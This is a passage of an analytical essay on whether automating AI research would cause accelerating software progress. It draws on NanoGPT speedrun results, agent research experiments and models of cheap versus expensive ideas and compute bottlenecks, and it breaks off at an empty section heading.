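However, the history of the speedrun shows why it is risky to declare a field exhausted. The record was about three minutes in January 2025 and had barely changed by July, after contestants had applied more than a dozen known optimizations. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants then cut it to two minutes and 20 seconds by the autumn, often with improvements that nobody had published elsewhere. By June 2026 the record time was less than half what it had been in July 2025.

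METR estimates that the first two years of the speedrun took only about 1,650 hours of human work, which is less than one full-time year for one person. Even if the true figure is several times higher, a laboratory with thousands of automated researchers could do that much work in an hour, not counting the published research that contestants drew on. METR interviewed two contributors, who had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on chips, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Automation should help most with research that is limited by labour rather than by chips.

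Leading laboratories have put far more work into their own training code, so there may be less left to improve. But AlphaEvolve found its 23% speedup in a kernel that Google was already using to train its most important models. Laboratories also change their models every few months, so engineers may never have time to perfect one version before moving on to the next.

Some evidence also comes from outside the speedrun. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

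The result is better evidence about the agents than about the supply of cheaply testable ideas. People had found a valuable idea whose benefit evidently shows up in fairly small experiments, so such ideas had not run out before the paper appeared. The agents had enough chips to test ideas of this kind but did not come up with a comparable one. However, this is only one method, and Fable 5, which did worst here, was the best of the 18 models in Prime Intellect's August experiment.

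The evidence does not favour the strong form of the objection, that hardly any gains from cheaply testable ideas remain. A weaker form is harder to dismiss, because AI agents are already making some of these gains while people still direct the research. Some will therefore be gone by the time a laboratory fully automates its work, and the initial burst of progress would be smaller because part of it had already happened.

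### What refills the stock

The opposite objection is that ideas that take little compute to test will not run out, because research keeps creating more of them. New designs, better models and human discoveries can each produce such ideas, but they would not all continue at the same rate if compute were fixed.

**Changing the training recipe makes failed tests worth repeating**, because a setting that was best for one optimizer may be wrong for another. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, Claude Opus 5 returned to a setting it had already tuned, found that a different value worked better with the new recipe, and set a new record. Kimi K3 removed two components that had once helped, after another change made them useless. Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. Late in its run, it returned to an old idea and saved 31 steps, about 5% of its total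 improvement.

This can extend the cheap phase by a long way without making it endless. Suppose the stock contains four doublings of efficiency, and that each doubling researchers achieve opens up another 0.3 doublings of cheap follow-up work. The follow-up work creates follow-up work of its own, so the total is

4 + 4 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.3) = 5.7 doublings

If this number were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the total would be 20 doublings. The stock would eventually run out unless the number were at least 1. Nobody has measured it for AI research. Retuning may also add less than it seems, since some of it only restores performance lost in switching to the new design.

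Retuning needs no additional chips, so it could continue under fixed compute. But it depends on a supply of new designs, and it is less clear where those would come from. If they are optimizers like Muon, researchers can find and test them on a few chips, and small experiments could keep generating ideas for more small experiments. If they are architectures whose benefits show only in near-frontier experiments, the number of large tests limits how often new tuning work appears. Automated researchers might finish tuning each new architecture in days and then wait months for the next.

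**Better models find improvements that earlier ones missed.** The two older models in METR's trials found no gains in code where newer ones found gains of 1–1.5%. In the August experiment, GPT-5.5 saved 56 steps on its first day, while Fable 5 saved 280 from the same starting point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in AI R&D are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

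These comparisons do not show how much of the advantage comes from better reasoning, because newer models were also trained on more recent papers. Prime Intellect notes that the models' training cutoff dates differed. It found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. A model that applies a technique published last winter is using an existing idea that was missing from an older model's training data.

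On TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of how well models design experiments, the leading models' efficiency with experiment compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores did not speed up similarly, doubling about every 14.6 months. Over a year, these rates imply a 16-fold rise in efficiency but only a 1.8-fold rise in final score. The recent efficiency trend covers less than a year, and the uncertainty range for its doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months.

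A model that needs a sixteenth of the compute to reach the same result will work through the available ideas sooner. This is very useful when chips are scarce, and it could allow tests of some ideas that used to need too much compute. But unless the model can also get further than its predecessors, it will mainly use up the ideas that need little compute faster. TasteVal's eight tasks may have ceilings that hold down the final scores, in which case the gap between the two rates would be weak evidence about research in general.

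With compute fixed, software progress could still produce better models, which is the feedback loop that r describes. These models would probably arrive more slowly than they do now, because recent generations have benefited from growing numbers of chips as well as better algorithms, and the gains from adding chips would stop. A slowdown in software progress would then also delay the models able to find the next group of cheaply testable ideas.

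**Human discoveries give agents more to work on.** This claim has the most direct support. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, the agents set new records in every session, and the best was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. They were good at tuning and combining methods, but they needed new human records to keep improving. Claude's best recipe included Contra-Muon, a human variation on Muon. Claude found it only because a restart led it to check the contest's public submissions again. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new in one session, neither agent improved on the baseline.

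Karpathy's second round of autoresearch followed a similar course. He told the agent to look for inspiration in the NanoGPT speedrun, and it came back with architecture changes as well as more tuning. These changes helped cut his model's training time from 1.8 hours to 1.65. The agent had found a new supply of easily tested ideas, most of which had come from people.

Humans could continue to make discoveries of this kind under fixed compute, since contestants made them with a few thousand dollars' worth of chips, but the number of human researchers would not grow much. If a laboratory ran a million agents that could tune and combine existing ideas but seldom invent new ones, the agents would soon use up each new discovery. Progress on ideas that take little compute to test would then fall back towards the pace of human invention. A fully automated researcher would make such discoveries itself.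 The replenishment seen so far therefore supports lasting acceleration only if future systems can replace the people who have supplied the new ideas.

### From one contest to a laboratory

In the records, the yield of cheap tests usually falls within days when one model works on one problem, and jumps when a better model takes over. For human participants in the speedrun, the yield fell steeply once they had run out of published techniques to import, then stayed roughly level for more than a year. There is no public record of the yield across a whole laboratory.

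That gap matters because researchers in a contest cannot switch to another field when ideas run low. The August experiment allowed no changes to the data or the model. A laboratory whose optimizer research was producing less could move its agents to data filters, kernels or the later stages of training. Its overall yield might hold up for years even as one field after another ran low on ideas. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in six categories of AI research and development, and the speedrun covers only a few.

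Other differences make agents look more productive in contests than they would be in a laboratory. People who test agents choose problems with quick, clear results, as Recursive says it did. Such problems contain an unusually large share of cheaply testable ideas, so gains on them are weak evidence of how large that share is elsewhere. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly criticizes tests that cover only narrow, verifiable tasks. In the study it discusses, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

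Agents may also already know the answers. METR set aside some early speedrun trials, which had started from a 2024 record, after Claude Opus 4.7 applied later records from memory. Popular tests are especially prone to this problem. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Miller and colleagues (2025) turned 19 of the contest's improvements into tasks for agents to reproduce, and METR (2026) used a restricted version of the speedrun to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Laboratories have not disclosed whether they train their models on the contest. If they do, a rising yield could reflect practice on that one contest.

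Finally, gains in a small model may not carry over to a large one. The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters, and the speedrun's maintainer thought that most of the changes agents made in METR's trials would be of little use elsewhere. But some gains do carry over. Cunningham and Shetty note that developers have used Muon in a model with a trillion parameters. An agent that finds a method like Muon is more useful to a laboratory than one that finds a hundred settings specific to a tiny model, even if both save the same amount of time in the speedrun.

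OpenRSI, an early-stage project with academic and industry partners, plans tasks in which a single run would use about 18,000 H100-hours, roughly eleven times as many chip-hours as Fable 5's nine-day run. That would still be less than 2% of the 1.2 million chip-hours in the earlier example of an architecture test.

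## How two stocks of ideas make returns rise and then fall

Most models of AI research describe software with a single number, its overall efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty point out that such models cannot distinguish shallow improvements from deep ones. In these models, two laboratories with equally efficient software have the same prospects, even if one has used up its easy ideas and the other has hardly started on them. A model in which returns rise and then fall because ideas run out has to track at least two stocks of ideas.

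This calculation starts with a mix of cheap-to-test and expensive-to-test ideas, limits how much the cheap ones can achieve alone, then estimates how much the expensive ones can add. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured either stock.

### Step 1: the mix of ideas

The feedback parameter is r = λ × α / β, where λ accounts for duplicated work, β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and α is the weight of thinking relative to experiment compute. In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden use central values that give λ / β = 2.4, so r is 1.2 when α is 0.5.

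Davidson and Houlden apply one value of α to all research, but thinking should matter more for ideas that take little compute to test, since a shortage of chips seldom limits research on them. They accept a version of this point when they say that experiments are much less of a bottleneck for improvements made after the main training run.

Suppose α is 0.8 for cheap ideas and 0.2 for expensive ones, with λ and β unchanged:

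| | Cheap to test | Expensive to test |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| r | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Each doubling of software takes | 15% less time than the last | 9% more time than the last |

A laboratory that had only cheap ideas would therefore speed up, and one that had only expensive ideas would slow down.

There is a little evidence on the average value of α today. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers questioned by AI 2027, a forecasting project, expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If they are right, progress varies as compute to the power 0.22. That puts α at about 0.78, or about 0.63 if duplicated work weakens the returns to compute as well as to labour. The researchers' answers are guesses by people who have never worked under such a cut, and they don't show how α differs between kinds of ideas.

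Real laboratories work on both kinds at once. If cheap ideas supply a share m of current progress, the α that matters is the weighted average, so

r = 2.4 × (0.2 + 0.6 × m)

This equals 1 when m is 0.36, so total progress accelerates only if more than 36% of it comes from cheap ideas.

Growth in the number of automated researchers, by itself, shifts the mix of progress towards cheap ideas. Each doubling of software makes research on cheap ideas 17% faster and research on expensive ideas 9% slower. If each kind supplies half of all progress at first, the share from cheap ideas, m, rises to 78% after five doublings, and r rises from 1.2 to 1.6. Only depletion reverses this shift. When the cheap ideas run out, m falls to zero and r falls to 0.5.

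The pace itself also drops, because the laboratory loses all the progress that came from cheaply testable ideas. In this example, the overall pace has risen by 43% after five doublings. If the cheaply testable ideas ran out then, the pace would drop to about a third of its starting level and fall by another 9% with each further doubling.

### Step 2: the growth-spurt model

Cheap ideas can also stop mattering before they run out. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a model in which AI needs two processes and the compute costs of the two add up:

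1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A is overall efficiency, and A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two parts. AI helps researchers improve only the second part. In the depletion argument, researchers can test improvements to the second part with little compute, but they need large training runs to improve the first.

Suppose a job uses 100 units of compute, 10 in the first part and 90 in the second. If researchers make the second part ten times as efficient, the job uses 9 + 10 = 19 units, a 5.3-fold gain. If they make it a hundred times as efficient, the job uses 10.9 units, a 9.2-fold gain. The total gain can never exceed tenfold, however much the second part improves, because the first part still uses 10 units. Ord describes how explosive growth can be the early part of an S-curve, in which some limiting term, here those 10 units, starts out tiny and eventually dominates.

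Cunningham and colleagues show that progress on the second part eventually stops raising overall efficiency. To find where acceleration ends, let s be the second part's share of the compute that the job still uses. A 1% rise in A2 then raises A by s%. Suppose also that research on the second part follows the usual rule:

growth rate of A2 ∝ A^k × A2^(−β)

The exponent k is the strength of the feedback, so a 1% rise in overall efficiency makes research on the second part k% faster. As before, β measures how much harder improvements become to find. Since A grows s times as fast as A2,

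growth rate of A ∝ s × A^k × A2^(−β)

When A2 rises by 1%, each of these three factors changes:

- s falls by (1 − s)%, because the second part now makes up less of the cost.
- A^k rises by k × s%.
- A2^(−β) falls by β%.

Growth accelerates only while the rise outweighs the two falls, which means k × s > (1 − s) + β, or

s > (1 + β) / (1 + k)

With β at 0.5 and k at 1, the threshold for s is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Growth speeds up at s = 0.8, where the rise is 0.8% and the falls add up to 0.7%, and slows down at s = 0.7, where the rise is 0.7% and the falls add up to 0.8%.

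If the job starts at 90 + 10 units, s reaches 0.75 at 30 + 10. The total has then fallen from 100 units to 40, so growth accelerates for the first 2.5-fold gain out of a possible 10-fold. If the job starts at 99 + 1, s reaches 0.75 at 3 + 1, and growth accelerates for the first 25-fold gain out of a possible 100-fold. The table shows the growth rate of overall efficiency in both cases, with the starting rate set to 1.

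| Gain so far, as a share of the maximum | s | Growth rate, starting from s = 0.9 | Growth rate, starting from s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.93 | 2.54 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

In the spurt that starts from 0.9, growth peaks only 20% above its starting rate, so an observer might miss the spurt. The slowdown afterwards is much easier to see.

A larger stock of gains from cheaply testable ideas lengthens the accelerating phase but doesn't change how much progress remains after the peak. With these values of β and k, acceleration always ends when a fourfold gain, or two doublings, remains. The accelerating phase therefore covers 1.3 of the 3.3 doublings in the first case and 4.6 of the 6.6 in the second.

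The threshold depends heavily on the feedback. With Davidson and Houlden's central λ and β, and an α of 0.8 for cheap ideas, k is 0.48 and the threshold is 0.84. Growth then accelerates only for the first 1.6-fold of a 10-fold gain, or the first 16-fold of a 100-fold gain. With an α of 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.96, so a laboratory that started at 0.9 would see no acceleration. If k is no larger than β, the threshold is at least 1 and growth never accelerates. This is the condition from Step 1, because the second part on its own has an r of k / β, but a bottleneck in the first part makes the condition stricter.

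The slowdown in this model depends on the compute times of different parts adding up. The model suits kernels well, because the times of the operations in a training run do add up, and once one operation takes almost no time, making it faster saves almost nothing. It suits optimizers less well. A better optimizer reduces the number of training steps, and halving the number of steps halves the compute time of the run, however long each step takes. When gains multiply like this, progress on one part keeps its proportional effect on the whole, and acceleration could last until the cheaply testable ideas ran out.

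### Step 3: the size of the expensive stock

So far the first part has stood still. In practice a laboratory would go on testing expensive ideas, and what happens after the spurt depends on how many there are and how fast it can test them. Let the yield of the expensive stock, in doublings of efficiency per year, be

yield = starting yield × fraction of the stock remaining × A^θ

with A equal to 1 at the start. When half the stock is gone, the same tests produce half as much. The exponent θ (theta) measures how far better software cheapens the tests. If θ is 1, doubling efficiency lets the laboratory get twice as many equally informative tests from the same chips. If θ is 0, better software does not help with testing at all.

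θ could be 0 if an idea has to be tested at the largest scale the laboratory can reach. Suppose an architecture's advantage appears only in a run that uses 5,000 chips for ten days. A more efficient training method would produce a better model in that run, but testing the architecture at that scale would still take 5,000 chips and ten days. Epoch AI raises this possibility when it warns that software progress elsewhere might not substantially reduce the compute that experiments need. But if the test only has to reach a fixed level of performance, a method that halves the compute for that level also halves the compute for the test, and θ is close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. The section "Whether small experiments can replace large ones" covers the evidence on θ.

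**If θ is 0**, the yield falls from the start, because the stock is shrinking and nothing offsets this. Suppose the expensive ideas initially yield two doublings a year. The yield then halves after about 7 years if the stock starts with 20 doublings, and after about 14 years if it starts with 40. A larger stock makes the slow phase longer, but it can't restore acceleration, no matter how large it is.

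This is close to the sceptic's case that Davidson sets out in Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks. The sceptic accepts that automated researchers would use experiment compute better up to a point, but argues that beyond it each new idea needs more experiments and more compute than the last.

**If θ is positive**, the two forces compete. Suppose n doublings remain, and software improves by a hundredth of a doubling. The fraction remaining falls by 1/n per cent, and A^θ rises by 0.69 × θ per cent (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The yield therefore rises as long as

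n > 1.44 / θ

With θ at 0.3, the threshold is 4.8 doublings. Calculating the change over a whole doubling gives the same answer. The yield rises by about 11% when the stock falls from 10 doublings to 9 (0.9 × 2^0.3 ≈ 1.11), but falls by about 8% when the stock falls from 4 to 3 (0.75 × 2^0.3 ≈ 0.92).

The next table shows how far acceleration would go for different stocks, and how high the yield would climb compared with its starting level.

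| Expensive stock | θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings | No acceleration | No acceleration | First 5 doublings, peak 1.4 times the start |
| 20 doublings | No acceleration | First 6 doublings, peak 1.06 times | First 15 doublings, peak 5.7 times |
| 40 doublings | No acceleration | First 26 doublings, peak 2.1 times | First 35 doublings, peak about 180 times |

When θ is small, crossing the threshold makes little difference. With 20 doublings and a θ of 0.1, progress accelerates but never gets more than 6% faster.

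The last entry in the table is not believable. If progress starts at two doublings a year, a peak of 180 times that rate would mean about one doubling a day, but a single large test takes ten days. The formula leaves out Ord's generation time, which limits how fast one system can follow another. An explosion based on ideas that need large tests would reach this limit much earlier than one based on ideas that need only small tests.

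Cunningham and colleagues divide software efficiency into training efficiency and inference efficiency (how little compute finished models need to run). As long as progress in each helps research on the other, an acceleration in one also accelerates the other. But they describe a case in which better inference stops helping research on training, so inference efficiency can accelerate while training efficiency does not. A laboratory in that position could run ever more automated researchers without making its models much more capable.

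### From spurt to stall, plateau or second wave

An example with both stocks shows how much θ matters. Suppose that software doubled four times a year before automation, and that each kind of idea supplied half of the progress. After automation, the first doubling from cheaply testable ideas takes 11 days, and each later one takes 15% less time, as in Step 1. That stock contains seven doublings. The seventh takes about four days, and the laboratory completes all seven in under two months.

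If θ is 0, expensive ideas still yield two doublings a year. The laboratory gets about nine doublings in the first year and just under two in the second, which is half its pace before automation. If θ is 0.1, the seven doublings from cheap ideas make the expensive tests 1.6 times as productive, and progress continues at about 3.2 doublings a year, still below the old pace. If θ is 0.3, the expensive tests become 4.3 times as productive and yield 8.6 doublings a year, more than twice the old pace. Progress falls steeply from its peak in all three cases. But in the third, the cheap ideas have made the laboratory permanently better at testing expensive ones, and progress will speed up again if the remaining expensive ideas can yield more than 4.8 doublings.

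The spurt ends abruptly in this example because the cheaply testable ideas stay equally productive until they run out. If their yield falls as the stock shrinks, the rule from Step 3 applies to them too. Their feedback exponent is λ × α = 0.48, so acceleration ends when three doublings remain (1.44 / 0.48). A laboratory with fewer than three doublings left when it automates its research gets no spurt from these ideas.

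That gives four main outcomes, with the thresholds for these illustrative values:

| Outcome | Cheap stock at full automation | Expensive stock when the cheap one runs low | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spurt | Three doublings or fewer | θ is 0, or no more than 1.44 / θ doublings remain | An initial speed-up, then slowing from the start |
| Spurt then stall | More than three doublings | Many doublings remain, but θ is 0 or the stock is below 1.44 / θ | Acceleration, a steep fall, then years of slower progress |
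| Spurt then plateau | More than three doublings | Almost nothing remains that the existing chips can test or use | Acceleration, then almost no progress until there are more chips |
| Two waves | More than three doublings | More than 1.44 / θ doublings remain | Acceleration, a dip, then a second acceleration |

If the stock of cheaply testable ideas is small, the stock of expensive ones is large, and θ is high, progress starts slowly and accelerates later. If the second wave starts before the first ends, there may be no dip, and the two waves would look like one long acceleration.

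A plateau does not require researchers to run out of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A equals T. With T fixed at 1,000 units, capability stops at a million, however good the algorithms become. Research beyond that point is not wasted, though. If the laboratory later doubles its compute and already has algorithms good enough for the larger runs, capability quadruples. A plateau under fixed compute could therefore end with a jump when new chips arrive.

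More chips could also bring a second wave when θ is 0. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one research sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Because their model lets compute grow, its results are consistent with a stall in software progress but suggest that the stall might be short.

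### Which assumptions do the work

The most important assumption in Step 3 is about how ideas get harder to find. Step 1 implies that expensive ideas can never sustain acceleration, since their r is 0.5, but Step 3 implies that they can if the stock is large enough. The results differ because Step 1 uses a constant β of 0.25, so every doubling of software makes the next one harder by the same proportion. In Step 3, difficulty comes only from the shrinking stock, which is equivalent to a β of 1.44 / n, where n is the number of doublings left. With 40 doublings left, β is only 0.04, and it does not reach 0.25 until about six are left.

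Ideas could get steadily harder while the stock also runs down, in which case acceleration would require n > 1.44 / (θ − β). With β at 0.25, a θ of 0.3 would need 29 doublings rather than 4.8, and with a θ of 0.1, no number of doublings would be enough. If the usual models of research are right about β, a second wave is therefore much less likely than the simple rule suggests.

Another assumption is that α stays constant within each stock. If research input has an upper limit, as in one of the cases in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, returns can fall with only one stock of ideas. For example, let research input be 2 / (1/L + 1/C), where L is labour and C is experiment compute, measured so that they start out equal. The weight of thinking is then C / (C + L), which starts at one half and gives an r of 1.2. After one doubling of software, labour is twice as large,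 the weight is a third and r is 0.8. After two doublings, r is 0.5. Returns fall because labour outgrows experiment compute, even though no ideas have run out.

A fall in r from above 1 to below 1 is consistent with both the depletion argument and a general shortage of experiment compute. Under the two-stock model, the fall should come when one kind of idea runs out, and extra labour should still speed up research on any other ideas that take little compute to test, if any remain.

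The model also assumes the stocks are fixed. If instead expensive ideas yield two doublings a year and each of those opens up half a doubling of cheap follow-up work, total progress is three doublings a year. The follow-up work makes progress during a stall faster, but does not make it accelerate.

Researchers might also change what they look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many algorithms that work best in large runs because growing compute made them worth finding. A laboratory with fixed compute would have reason to look instead for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If it found them, the stock of cheaply testable ideas would be larger than past research suggests. Nobody knows how many of these small-run algorithms exist, since the leading companies have had little reason to look for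 them.

### A continuous range of test costs

The most obviously false assumption is the sharp split into two stocks. Testing an idea can take anywhere from a fraction of a chip-hour to millions of chip-hours, and many ideas fall in between. The boundary between ideas that take little compute to test and those that take a lot also moves when the number of researchers changes.

Suppose a laboratory has 50,000 chips for experiments, which supply 1.2 million chip-hours a day. If a thousand human researchers each start ten tests a day, each test can use 120 chip-hours on average. If a million automated researchers do the same, the average falls to 0.12. A six-minute kernel test on one chip uses 0.1 chip-hours, which is within that average, but a single run of the NanoGPT speedrun, at about 86 seconds on eight chips, uses 0.19. The same idea could therefore take a small fraction of the compute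 available per test to human researchers, but more than the amount available to automated researchers. Automated researchers could respond by thinking for longer before each test, but then the extra labour would produce fewer extra tests.

To see what a continuous range does to the result, sort the ideas into bands, with each band ten times as expensive to test as the one before. Assume that every band contains D doublings and takes the same number of tests, and that chips set the pace. By the time the laboratory has finished one band, its software is 2^D times as efficient, so the next band takes

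10 / 2^(θ × D)

times as long. If θ is 0, each band takes ten times as long as the last. A laboratory that finished the first band in a day would need 10 days for the second, 100 days for the third and almost three years for the fourth. Progress slows down severely, but there is no single moment at which it stalls.

Progress speeds up from band to band only if θ × D is more than 3.3. If θ is 1, each tenfold increase in test cost has to make at least a tenfold efficiency gain available. If θ is 0.3, it has to make at least 11 doublings available, a gain of about 2,000-fold. This resembles the condition for self-sustaining progress in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. Whether progress speeds up depends much more on how densely ideas are packed at the next level of cost than on the total number still undiscovered.

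Returns can rise and then fall even without a sharp split. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the first band contains 12 doublings, the second 6, the third 3 and so on. The pace in the second band is then 3.2 times the pace in the first, but the third band's pace is only 0.4 times the second's, and the fourth's is 0.14 times the third's. Progress accelerates once and then slows, because gains become sparser as tests become more expensive.

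Tadepalli's model shows that a continuous range can also favour lasting acceleration. It ranks research tasks by how long they take a human expert, and assumes that the lengths of the longest tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which very long tasks are rare but there is no maximum length. On Tadepalli's central estimate, each time the length of task that AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before, however much it has already automated. The remaining human work is still a bottleneck, but it shrinks with each doubling.

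In Tadepalli's central case it shrinks fast enough. The return on extending AI to longer tasks is 3.45 and the return on making automated work more efficient is 1.07, which puts both above the threshold of 1. Both exceed it in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The growth-spurt model's results differ so much because its bottleneck, the first part, never improves. Large experiments would be a shrinking bottleneck, like Tadepalli's, if better software steadily reduced the compute they need, and a fixed one if it did not. The steep fall in the two-stock example would occur only if many ideas took minutes to test, many took weeks on thousands of chips, and few were in between.

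## Whether small experiments can replace large ones

A stall depends on the fourth premise of the depletion argument, that cheap tests cannot replace costly ones.

### Near-frontier experiments

In Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson points out that a laboratory whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as the models it tests stay equally capable. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, such as those that use 1% as much compute as the largest training runs. Better software does not reduce the number of chips the largest runs use, so it does not increase the number of near-frontier experiments the laboratory can run.

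Based on Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute, excluding final training runs, would have paid for only about 900 experiments that each cost 1% as much as those runs. On the same budget, a laboratory with a million automated researchers could run about one such experiment a year for every 1,100 researchers.

Davidson gives the sceptic two answers. The first is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. The second is that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small beside GPT-4's training run, but it uses far more computing power than researchers had a few years earlier.

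Tests of AI ideas have grown in absolute terms but shrunk relative to the models they are meant to improve. In Barnett's sample of published ideas, the compute used in tests grew at a rate that would multiply it about 100-fold in five years. Training runs grew faster, so the size of tests relative to training runs would fall to a twelfth of its former level over the same period.

This is good evidence that tests need not grow as fast as the largest training runs. It is weaker evidence about fixed compute, because tests would then stop growing in absolute terms. Chan and colleagues add that some past software gains may have been possible only because training runs were growing, which would have hidden any harm from the shortage of near-frontier experiments. The record is also of little help in estimating how much faster progress could have been with a thousand times as many researchers and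 the same number of large tests.

Josephson and Davidson disagree less than it first appears. Josephson accepts that laboratories do not need constant frontier runs, because mid-sized experiments, together with theory and good judgement, are probably enough to identify promising ideas. The two still disagree about how much smaller those experiments can be.

### How far thinking can replace compute

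Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is worth little without more of the other, and substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They often describe this with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights on the two inputs, as Davidson assumes, it is

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). At a ρ of −0.2, this maximum is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace.

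The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1 / (1 − ρ). It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. The table gives the maximum speeds and the speeds the formula implies for a thousandfold increase in labour.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
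| 0 | 1 | 32 | No limit |

These figures ignore duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so actual progress would be slower. The choice of ρ matters less at first than the last column suggests. With a thousand times the labour, raising ρ from −0.2 to 0 only triples the pace, but the gap becomes very large as labour keeps growing.

Davidson reports that studies of other industries put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. One study of US manufacturing implies about −0.4, which would cap software progress at about six times today's pace. He thinks ρ for AI research is more likely between −0.2 and 0. The industrial studies mostly cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They measure the effect of more workers, but not of cleverer or faster ones. Industries also seem to find better uses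 for plentiful labour when they have years to reorganise, and automated researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

He also finds a maximum below ten implausible, given everything unlimited labour could do. But his list of what it could do includes running experiments at smaller scales, and the usefulness of those experiments is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks small runs are misleading has little reason to accept the higher maximum.

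A better objection to a low ρ is that the formula then limits the gains from adding either input alone. With ρ at −0.4, no amount of extra compute could make a fixed research staff more than about six times as productive. Compute at the leading laboratories has grown far faster than their staff, so more chips should be almost worthless to them, but they keep buying more. This objection is much weaker if the input that matters is near-frontier experiments, since their number has not grown in the same way.

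### Two opposite estimates

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to measure σ from the way laboratories spend their money. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in this period. A laboratory that can easily replace researchers with chips should respond by using far more compute per employee. They estimated the strength of this response with the equation

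ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and σ is 1, a laboratory uses ten times as much compute per employee and splits its spending between compute and labour as before. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes, and the laboratory would then use about 380 times as much compute per employee.

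They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute used in the firm's training runs. This reversed the price trend, because training runs grew so much that an experiment at a given fraction of their size became more expensive even as a unit of compute got cheaper. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if researchers could not do without them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

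Neither estimate is very reliable. Laboratories do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, which would make compute and labour mild complements. The second stayed close to or below zero in their other checks.

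Cunningham and colleagues suggest more direct ways to find out. Laboratories could give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The choice between the two models matters more than either estimate because it affects θ, the exponent for how strongly software improvements reduce the compute each test needs. θ is 0 if the input is near-frontier experiments but can be above 0 if the input is raw compute, although Whitfill and Wu leave this effect out of their baseline equation.

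Better extrapolation could make θ positive and avoid a stall even in the second case, but only if it kept improving. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor, x, for how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can learn about a full-sized run from one a thousandth as large, x is 1,000. A constant x makes every chip more useful but does not affect whether progress accelerates. For θ to be 0.3, x would have to grow fast enough to shrink the smallest informative run by about 19% each time software doubled, or tenfold over 11 doublings.

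### Choosing data with small models

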